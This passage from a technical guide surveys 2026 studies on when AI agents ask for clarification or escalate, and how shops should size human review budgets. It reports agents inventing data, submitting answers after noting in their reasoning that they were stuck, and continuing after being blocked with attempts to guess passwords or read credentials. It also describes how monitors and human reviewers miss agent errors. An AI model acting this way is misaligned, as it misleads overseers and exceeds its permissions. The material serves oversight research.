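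*Multi-Head Latent Control* (2026) proposes a design between these two options. Small add-on networks read the model's internal states as it writes. One predicts whether a stronger model should take over, and another chooses whether to ask for information, use a tool, decline or continue. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent out models rarely provide.

### HiL-Bench

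In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask when they lack information. Annotators took 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions from existing benchmarks and added three to five *blockers* to each, which are gaps the agent can't resolve alone. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% were missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a question about "quick pit stops". Another 36% were requests with several reasonable readings, and 22% were contradictions.

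Each blocker had to be realistic and have one exact answer that the agent could neither guess nor find in the files. Answering one blocker could not reveal another. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking, and that at least one model solved close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

Most blockers appear only once work has begun. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database question but not open the database, it found 11% of the blockers, compared to 61% when it had full access.

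The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses a language model to compare each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns that blocker's stored answer; otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and each question can resolve at most one blocker.

The score, *Ask-F1*, combines precision (the share of questions that target a blocker) with recall (the share of blockers resolved):

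Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions that resolve four of them. Its precision is 4/50 = 0.08 and its recall is 4/5 = 0.80, so its Ask-F1 is 0.128 / 0.88 = 0.145. An agent that resolves the same four blockers with five questions scores 0.80. An agent that asks only one question, which resolves one blocker, has a precision of 1.00 but a recall of 0.20, so it scores 0.33.

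In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks and model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 55% | 14% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 54% | 23% | 32% | 1.7 |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 36% | 59% | 45% | 6.6 |
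| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 54% | 61% | 58% | 4.5 |
| Programming, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 57% | 24% | 33% | 1.5 |
| Programming, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 52% | 27% | 36% | 1.8 |
| Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 48% | 36% | 41% | 2.7 |
| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 26% | 35% | 30% | 4.7 |

The drop is steep partly because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it finds all four in 14% of attempts. Over three attempts, it has a 36% chance of finding all four in at least one attempt.

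The two GPT models asked too few questions, one or two for about four blockers. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called economic_resilience to represent "stable economic conditions", even though, according to the notes, the column did not exist in the production database. Gemini asked too many questions on the database tasks, where only about a third of them addressed a blocker. Claude asked about as often on programming tasks as on database tasks, but the share of its questions that addressed a blocker was half as high on programming.

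Claude also sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer. Among database failures that a language model had classified as pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information, this happened in 9 of 20 without the tool and 8 of 20 with it.

A later model, GPT-5.5, solved 32% of the programming tasks and 27% of the database tasks when it had to ask. Current models still ask rarely, and often about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested computer-use agents with simulated users who left some requirements unsaid, mostly on tasks that involved finding information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model did so in more than 5%. Of 609 questions from all models, 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

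Every HiL-Bench task contains blockers, so its precision score doesn't measure whether an agent stays quiet when a request is clear. The clarification-seeking study described earlier tested this by leaving half of its tasks intact. A shop where most refund requests are clear needs to test its agent on both kinds of task, those with blockers and those without.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. After it was trained on 120 tasks of one kind, its precision, recall and share of solved tasks rose on 30 new tasks of that kind. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

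This reward favors asking. In a task with four blockers, a hit earns 0.3 plus 0.25 for coverage, so a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of hitting. A team that trains its own agent should base the penalty on how much a question burdens its customers, and include clear requests in the training data.

### Agents that carry on after they are blocked

Agents also often ask late or never when the obstacle is plainly visible. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added faults to the software environment of 102 solvable programming tasks. Six *persistent* faults, such as source files the agent had no permission to change, needed outside help. Two *temporary* faults cleared by themselves. In one, a Git command failed once; in the other, the environment rejected two calls and then recovered. Other conditions blocked only testing or removed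 the bug in advance.

For each lasting fault, the researchers defined what counts as enough evidence. For a locked source file, for example, the agent had to see its edit refused and then either find that the file belongs to the administrator or fail to change the permissions. For a lost connection, they required three failures in a row, because the temporary fault produces only two.

Eight models tried the tasks with and without a tool called escalate_to_human, with a limit of 80 steps. Even without the tool, an agent could stop and mark its work as unverified. The table covers pairs of runs with persistent faults in which both runs collected sufficient evidence.

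| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average step at which evidence was sufficient | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average tool calls after that | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of the evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs stopped by a limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after the evidence | 3.9% | 0.7% |

The unsafe requests included attempts to guess passwords and read protected credentials. In these pairs, every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it was blocked.

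The tool came with an instruction to hand over persistent faults, so the study can't separate their effects. Their combined effect varied by model. For Kimi K2.5, the share of runs that hit a limit fell by 73 percentage points. Qwen3-Coder-30B escalated in only 20% of runs with persistent faults.

Easier escalation also led to some early handovers. Ten runs, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5, escalated during the temporary environment fault, which would have cleared after two failed calls. None of the ten had changed any code before handing over. Terra's repair rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, a drop of 13 runs out of 204, so the nine early handovers can't explain all of it. The drop was not statistically significant by the study's strict standard, and the average over all eight models fell by one point or less for each temporary fault. Still, an instruction to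 escalate should also tell the agent which errors to retry first.

GPT-5.6 Terra, used as an automated judge, rated 74% of the escalation messages as sufficient for someone to act on. Nearly all of them named the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% described the agent's progress incompletely. The judge rated its own messages highest, and nobody has checked its ratings against human ratings.

### Knowing and acting

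In both studies, some agents had the information they needed to stop but went on anyway. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports more generally that models carry signals about their own reliability but often don't use them to regulate what they do.

A better uncertainty signal may therefore help little. Suppose 100 refunds need a question to the customer. The current signal flags 80 of them because the estimate falls below the threshold before payment, but the agent asks in only 30 of those 80. If the agent kept asking in the same share of flagged cases, a perfect signal that flagged all 100 would raise the number of questions from 30 to about 38. Asking in every case the current signal flags would raise it to 80.

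Chen and colleagues tested a rule-based monitor to help Qwen3-Coder-30B, the model that rarely escalated, act on the evidence it had. The monitor watched for patterns such as the agent being refused both an edit and a permission change on a file owned by an administrator. When it detected one, it added a reminder and a partly completed escalation message to the agent's context. The agent still decided what to do. If it escalated, software repaired the environment and let it continue.

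Across 510 pairs of runs with persistent faults, escalations rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, and solved tasks from 7.6% to 21.8%. Most of the additional escalations involved files the agent couldn't read or change, a type of fault the rules described well. The monitor sent no reminders about lost connections, because repeated failures alone don't show whether a fault will last. Escalations in the lost-connection runs went from 62 to 59 of 102.

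Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*. An agent drafted an answer, then either decided for itself whether to get help or left the decision to a separate program. The researchers kept the *missed-support error* equal for both designs. Of the cases where help would have improved the answer, this is the share in which nobody asked for it. If help would have corrected 50 refunds and the agent handled 10 of those alone, the error is 20%.

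The program asks for help when its score is above a threshold, and it adjusts both as it learns when help was useful. It also asks in a small random share of the other cases, because otherwise it would never detect the ones where help would have been useful but the score was too low.

In all 12 combinations of four task types and three models, programs that learned their score from a numerical representation of the task asked for help less often than the agent did. Using the agent's stated confidence as the score gave erratic results, and sometimes required far more requests than the agent made on its own. The results therefore favour a monitor that learns when help is useful over one that only reads the agent's confidence. However, the models were old by late 2026 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B), and each task involved a single decision about help instead of a long run.

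### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users did, but they also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. With experience, users seem to have moved from checking each action to watching for problems.

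*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%. After about 46% of prompts, users corrected or rejected the result or reported a failure. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent stopped to ask much less often than in Anthropic's earlier data. The two studies cover different users and periods, which may explain some of the gap.

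Neither study measured how many questions were necessary. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, some of which the agent might have obtained earlier by asking. But a correction doesn't prove that the agent had any sign it should ask.

Claude Code also has a separate monitor, called auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users had approved 93% of permission requests, and gives approval fatigue as a reason for introducing auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes a test that Anthropic published, in which 1,053 paid testers each received one planted request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. But a monitor for dangerous actions is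 unlikely to stop an authorized refund for the wrong headphones, so the shop would still need a success estimate.

### Combining the two designs

The refund shop can let the agent write the questions and let the monitor make sure that it doesn't skip them.

1. The agent gets a tool for asking and handing over, with an instruction that stopping is acceptable and a list of errors to retry first.
2. The monitor updates the success estimate after every step. When the estimate falls below the cost-based threshold, software adds the evidence to the agent's context, and the agent must either ask a question or point to the record that settles the doubt.
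3. If the doubt remains at step 7, the payment system waits for an answer from the customer or a reviewer. The agent can't override this.
4. A handover states what is blocked, what the agent has done and verified, what help it needs and when work can resume.

If the shop later trains its agent with the monitor in place, it should also test the agent without the monitor. *Harness Annealing* (2026) warns that such training can leave a model dependent on outside checks, and proposes withdrawing them gradually during training.

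The log should record the estimate and threshold at every step, the agent's stated confidence and the final outcome. For each question, it should also record the wording, whether the agent or the monitor raised it first, the answer and the agent's next action. The monitor should keep scoring after the agent asks, so that the shop can see whether the monitor would have raised the same doubt. The shop should also have someone check a small random sample of the refunds that neither the agent nor the monitor flagged, to find missed questions.

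| What the log shows | What failed | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate stayed high, nobody asked, and the refund was wrong | Detecting the doubt | The signal or the labels used to fit it |
| The estimate fell before step 8, but no question followed | Acting on the doubt | Make the alarm hold the payment |
| The agent asked about something already in the log, or escalated an error that a retry would have cleared | Choosing when to ask | The agent's instructions or training |
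| The customer answered, but the agent refunded the other pair | Using the answer | Check the payment against the answer |

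## Fit escalations to the reviewers' time

The cost-based threshold for escalating assumes that a reviewer is always free, but many teams rely heavily on a few people. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refund runs a day, and 150 would fail without review. Its monitor flags 60% of the failing runs before payment, along with 10% of the good ones. That makes 90 correct alerts and 85 false ones, so 51% of the 175 alerts are correct. Reviewers can check only 100 runs a day.

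If the reviewers take 100 of the 175 alerts in order of arrival, they will see about 51 of the failures. If a stricter threshold flags 44% of failing runs and 4% of good ones, it produces 66 correct alerts and 34 false ones, so the same 100 reviews cover 66 failures. The shop then misses 24 failures that the looser threshold would have flagged, in addition to the 60 that both miss. If a review costs 5 dollars and a wrong refund costs 50, checking the looser threshold's 75 extra alerts would cost 375 dollars and could prevent up to 1,200 dollars in losses. That is a good case for hiring more reviewers, but until the shop does, it needs a threshold that produces no more alerts than its current reviewers can check.

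| Failing runs per day | Threshold | Alerts | Failures flagged | Share of alerts that are right | Failures not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Looser | 175 | 90 | 51% | 60 |
| 150 | Stricter | 100 | 66 | 66% | 84 |
| 75 | Looser | 138 | 45 | 33% | 30 |
| 75 | Stricter | 70 | 33 | 47% | 42 |

If a better agent halves the failures, and the monitor still flags the same shares of good and failing runs, the looser threshold produces only 21% fewer alerts because the false alarms remain, and two out of three alerts are now false. The stricter threshold leaves 30 review slots unused, so the shop can loosen it until it gets 100 alerts again. That new threshold, between the original two, would flag about 38 of the 75 failures.

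### Risk-coverage curves

A *risk-coverage curve* shows this trade-off for every threshold. Coverage is the share of runs that the agent finishes without review, and risk is the share of those runs that fail. Without review, the shop has 100% coverage and a risk of 15%. With the stricter threshold, coverage is 90% and risk is 84/900, or 9.3%. With the looser one, coverage is 82.5% and risk is 7.3%. A monitor that flagged runs at random would leave the risk at 15% at every level of coverage, while a perfect one would reduce it to 5.6% at 90% coverage.

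The curve says nothing about what happens to the reviewed runs. If c is the coverage, a the success rate of unreviewed runs and h the share of reviewed runs that end well, the success rate of the agent and reviewers together is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

With the stricter threshold and an h of 0.90, the shop's R is 0.90 × 0.907 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.91. If h is only 0.60, R falls to 0.88, and the shop loses about half of its gain from review over the agent's 0.85.

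### Ranking a batch or deciding live

If the payments can wait until evening, the shop can rank all 1,000 prepared refunds and review the 100 with the lowest estimates. This always uses exactly 100 slots and needs only a good ranking, but customers have to wait for their refunds.

If payments go out during the day, the monitor has to decide on each run without knowing what comes later. A fixed threshold that produces 100 alerts on an average day will raise more alerts than reviewers can handle on about half of all days. If 300 runs would fail instead of 150, the stricter threshold raises 160 alerts, and the review slots run out five hours into an eight-hour day. A very doubtful refund in the afternoon then gets no review, although mildly doubtful ones did in the morning.

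One remedy is to reset the threshold every hour based on how many review slots remain. If 30 slots are left at noon and the shop expects another 500 runs, it can escalate 6% of them, so it sets the threshold at the value that 6% of recent estimates fall below.

The monitor can also adjust the threshold after every run:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (0.10 − e)

Here e is 1 if the monitor escalated the run and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With η at 0.01, each escalation lowers the threshold by 0.009, and each run that passes raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel when the monitor escalates 10% of runs. Adding them up over a day gives

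escalations = 0.10 × runs + (threshold at start − threshold at end) / η

If the threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.60 over 1,000 runs, the monitor has escalated 110 of them. A larger η keeps escalations closer to the budget but makes the monitor treat similar refunds less consistently.

Kiyani and colleagues also adjust their threshold as the system runs, but they aim to keep missed support below a limit rather than to reach a set number of requests. If their program checks a random 5% of the cases below the threshold, each case where support proves useful counts as 20, because it represents about 19 others that the program didn't check.

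This method does not keep to a budget, because it makes more requests on days with more failures. But it can help the shop work out which miss rates its budget can't support. With 100 slots and 150 failures, even a perfect monitor would leave 50 failures, a third of the total, unreviewed, so the shop can't promise to miss at most 20%. The random checks would also take 45 of the 100 slots. The method's mathematical guarantee is weak at this scale. With 5% random checks and 1,000 cases in which help was useful, it allows the error to exceed the limit by more than 80 percentage points, though in the experiments the error settled close to the limit.

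### What counts as deployable in READY

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the formula for R in *READY or Not* to decide whether a company can deploy an agent. They evaluate an *operating point*, which is an agent together with a rule for sending its work to people. Their READY framework uses one set of cases to look for the cheapest rule that reaches a target success rate, then tests that rule unchanged on new cases. The operating point qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on R reaches the target. If every review costs the same, the cheapest rule is the one that needs the fewest reviews.

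Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. One audit asked whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the patient's record, then gave a verdict and its confidence, and the rule escalated any verdict whose confidence was below a threshold. The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases, aiming five points above the target to allow for luck, and tested it on the other half. Over a range of targets, 95% of the rules qualified with that margin, compared with 46% without it.

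Nobody reviewed the escalated cases. The study assumed an h of 0.90 for all of them, however difficult they were. The table gives results for a target of 76%. Accuracy and AUROC come from the half used to choose the threshold.

| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC of confidence | Cases reviewed | R | Lower bound on R | Lowest h that still qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.68 | 22.4% | 0.839 | 0.807 | 0.69 |
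| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 0.856 | 0.826 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.81 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 0.762 | 0.725 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.76 |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5 needs a quarter fewer reviews because its confidence better separates right verdicts from wrong ones. GLM-5.2 needs the fewest reviews but fails the test, because its R is barely above the target and could easily fall below it on new cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different confidence values, and no threshold worked except one that sent every case to review.

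Most systems ended up well above the 76% target, so the review shares are not the minimum needed to reach it. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better signal. Qwen still needed 62% review, compared with 34% for MiniMax, because its nearest usable threshold gave an R of 0.874, far above the target. A team comparing agents should therefore look at several targets.

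The assumption about reviewers matters even more. Lowering h from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the average share of cases reviewed from 53% to 76% across all systems and targets. For GPT-5.4 at the 76% target, the share rose from 39% to 69%. The definition of success had a similar effect, with the average share rising from 53% to 70% when serious errors in the agent's procedure also counted as failures.

All of these results are about finished work. Stopping the refund agent before it pays changes the rest of the run, so the shop would have to test its rule live or in a simulator.

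### Questions that compete for one person

When one person supervises several agents, each question delays the answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can search existing records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it, and can have a question pending at the same time. The person is available with probability a in each period and answers at most one question per period. If a search succeeds before the person answers, the agent withdraws its question. The model penalizes delays, searches, questions and answers, and assumes that answers and successful searches are always correct.

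Suppose the missing fact is in the records with probability p, and a search finds it with probability α if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, this falls from 0.30 at the start to 0.14 after two failures and 0.04 after four. An agent with no other work left should follow two thresholds on the number of failed searches. One tells it when to ask, and the other tells it when to stop searching while it waits for an answer. The wait ends early if a search succeeds, so another search is worthwhile as long as

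q(k) × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period / a) > cost of a search

In one example, an answer and a period of delay each carry a penalty of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The waiting agent should search until it has failed five times. It should ask at once if the penalty for interrupting the person is at most 1.5, after one failed search if the penalty is 3, and after six if it is 60.

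It can be better for an agent to ask a person sooner when it has other work to do. It can do that work while it waits for a reply, whereas searching for the answer itself would take time away from the work. With nothing else to do, the agent would sit idle while it waited, so it should try a promising search first. In an example where a single search has a 50% chance of settling the question, adding one unit of other work makes asking immediately the better choice and raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75. Judging agents by how rarely they ask would penalize this behaviour.

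The best order for answering the waiting questions depends on the whole set. Suppose question A is urgent but has a 75% chance of an answer in the records, while question B is less urgent and has a 10% chance. If these are the only two, the person should answer A first. If there is also a question C that only the person can answer, they should answer B first while A's agent searches, because a successful search would free the next slot for C. Scoring each question separately therefore can't always give the right order. If every question needs the person and the agents have no other work, the person should answer the most urgent one first.

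Wang, Liu and Wang propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. Always asking had a cost 31% above the lowest possible, and searching once before asking had a cost 43% above it. A policy that ignored competition between tasks for the person's time was only 1.2% above the lowest possible cost in these small sets, but with 48 tasks, the pairwise policy's cost was 12% lower than that policy's.

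They also tested the policy with agents built on GPT-6.1 Sol that chose suppliers, while a scripted person answered the agents' questions. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the policy saved 11% on average compared with ignoring competition. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27 points. The policy saved nothing when searches were expensive and the person was always available.

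### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

Four experiments suggest that an h of 0.90 can be optimistic. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked people to approve or refuse actions, such as sending a file, that were sometimes unsafe because of earlier steps. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave people a coding agent whose work sometimes passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden defect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) had people use different displays to judge the answers from finished web searches.

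| Experiment | People | Mistakes shown | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 20 | 120 | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 20 | 120 | 33% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | 20 | 120 | 24% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | 71 | 61% |
| Yan, standing rules | 35 | 245 | 60% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | 23 per display | 35–61% |

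A full log helps reviewers, but reading it takes time. In the approval experiment, the median decision took 16 seconds with a short prompt and 39 with the log. The "linked evidence" display contained the same facts as the log, but connected the pending action to the earlier steps that mattered. For the refund agent, it might read: "The order contains two pairs. The customer did not say which. This refund is for the 40-dollar pair." Decisions with linked evidence took about five seconds less than with the log. Reviewers also approved fewer unsafe actions, but after adjustment the difference could be between 20 points fewer and 4 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each display.

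Pointing reviewers to evidence can also make them overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met them and linked each one to the relevant step. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with this display and 271 with the plain log. Overall accuracy hardly changed (77% with the display and 73% without it, among 12 people). But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 without it. A shop that shows reviewers the suspect step should therefore present it as an open question, without ticks that repeat the agent's own claims. None of these experiments used steps flagged by a monitor, so the shop would have to test this itself.

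Asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan let some participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. The rules cut prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions that went ahead was about 20 percentage points higher than when people had to approve each action. The participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

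Approval fatigue also makes past approvals unreliable as labels. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts. Automatic approval had contributed to 80 of the 290 file incidents examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). When the shop labels runs for training, it should not treat a reviewer's approval as proof that a refund was right.

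Reviewers' confidence is no better guide. In the coding experiment, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. 100 reviews would take 18 hours at the slower pace and just under 10 hours at the faster one. Part of the difference is the time reviewers needed to fix the defects they caught, so the result does not prove that slower reviews catch more.

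People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The samples are small, but they suggest that vigilance fades quickly.

A budget should therefore count minutes as well as reviews. Suppose five-minute reviews catch 60% of failures and ten-minute reviews catch 90%. With 500 minutes, the shop can give all 100 alerts a five-minute review and catch about 40 of the 66 failures. Or it can give the 50 most doubtful runs a ten-minute review. If 40 of those are failures, it catches 36. The shorter reviews catch slightly more here, but they would catch fewer if they found only half of the failures.

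A shop that wants quick answers also has to leave some slots free. In the standard queueing model, with one reviewer who handles 12.5 runs an hour and alerts that arrive at random, the average time from alert to decision is 24 minutes at 10 alerts an hour and eventually reaches two hours at 12.

### Random checks of unflagged runs

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs shows what the agent and the monitor both miss, but it also takes up review slots, so the shop has to decide how large the sample should be.

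Suppose the shop has improved its monitor and believes that about 2% of unflagged runs fail. To estimate that rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 750 runs

At ten checks a day, this takes 75 days. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 runs. If the shop only wants evidence that the rate is below 2%, 149 randomly chosen runs with no failures are enough, because such a sample would occur less than 5% of the time if the true rate were 2% or more.

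These figures assume that reviewers find every failure. If they find only 80%, a true rate of 2% will look like 1.6%, and the shop has to divide the observed rate by 0.8. It can estimate the share they find by adding unmarked past runs that contain known mistakes to the queue. If reviewers catch 24 of 30, the estimate is 80% with a margin of about 14 points, so this test also needs repeating. Later complaints can reveal failures missing from the log.

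The shop can check runs near the threshold more often than others, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it counts failures. If it checks 5% of the runs near the threshold and 1% of the rest, it counts each failure found near the threshold as 20 failures and each one found elsewhere as 100.

### Setting and revising the budget

1. Time a sample of careful reviews and convert the reviewers' hours into slots. Measure how many planted mistakes they catch at that speed.
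2. Divide the slots. Of 100, the shop might use 80 for alerts and 10 for random checks, and keep 10 free for bad days.
3. Draw the risk-coverage curve from past runs, using the estimates just before payment. Read off the risk at 92% coverage, which corresponds to 80 alerts per 1,000 runs, and calculate R with the measured success of the reviewers.
4. Test the chosen rule on runs that played no part in choosing it. If the lower bound on R misses the target, the shop needs more reviewers, a better monitor or fewer types of refund that the agent may handle.
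5. Adjust the threshold during the day according to the slots that remain. Decide in advance what happens when they run out. The payment system can hold large refunds until the next day and let small ones through, but it should never treat silence as approval.
6. Every week, record the number of alerts, the share that were right, the minutes per review, the waiting time and the failures found by random checks.
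7. Look separately at the least doubtful alerts that reviewers still had time to check. If a review costs 5 dollars and prevents a 50-dollar loss in more than one of ten such cases, more slots would pay for themselves. If it prevents fewer, the shop can cut the budget. Repeat the whole procedure after a change of agent, monitor or refund policy.
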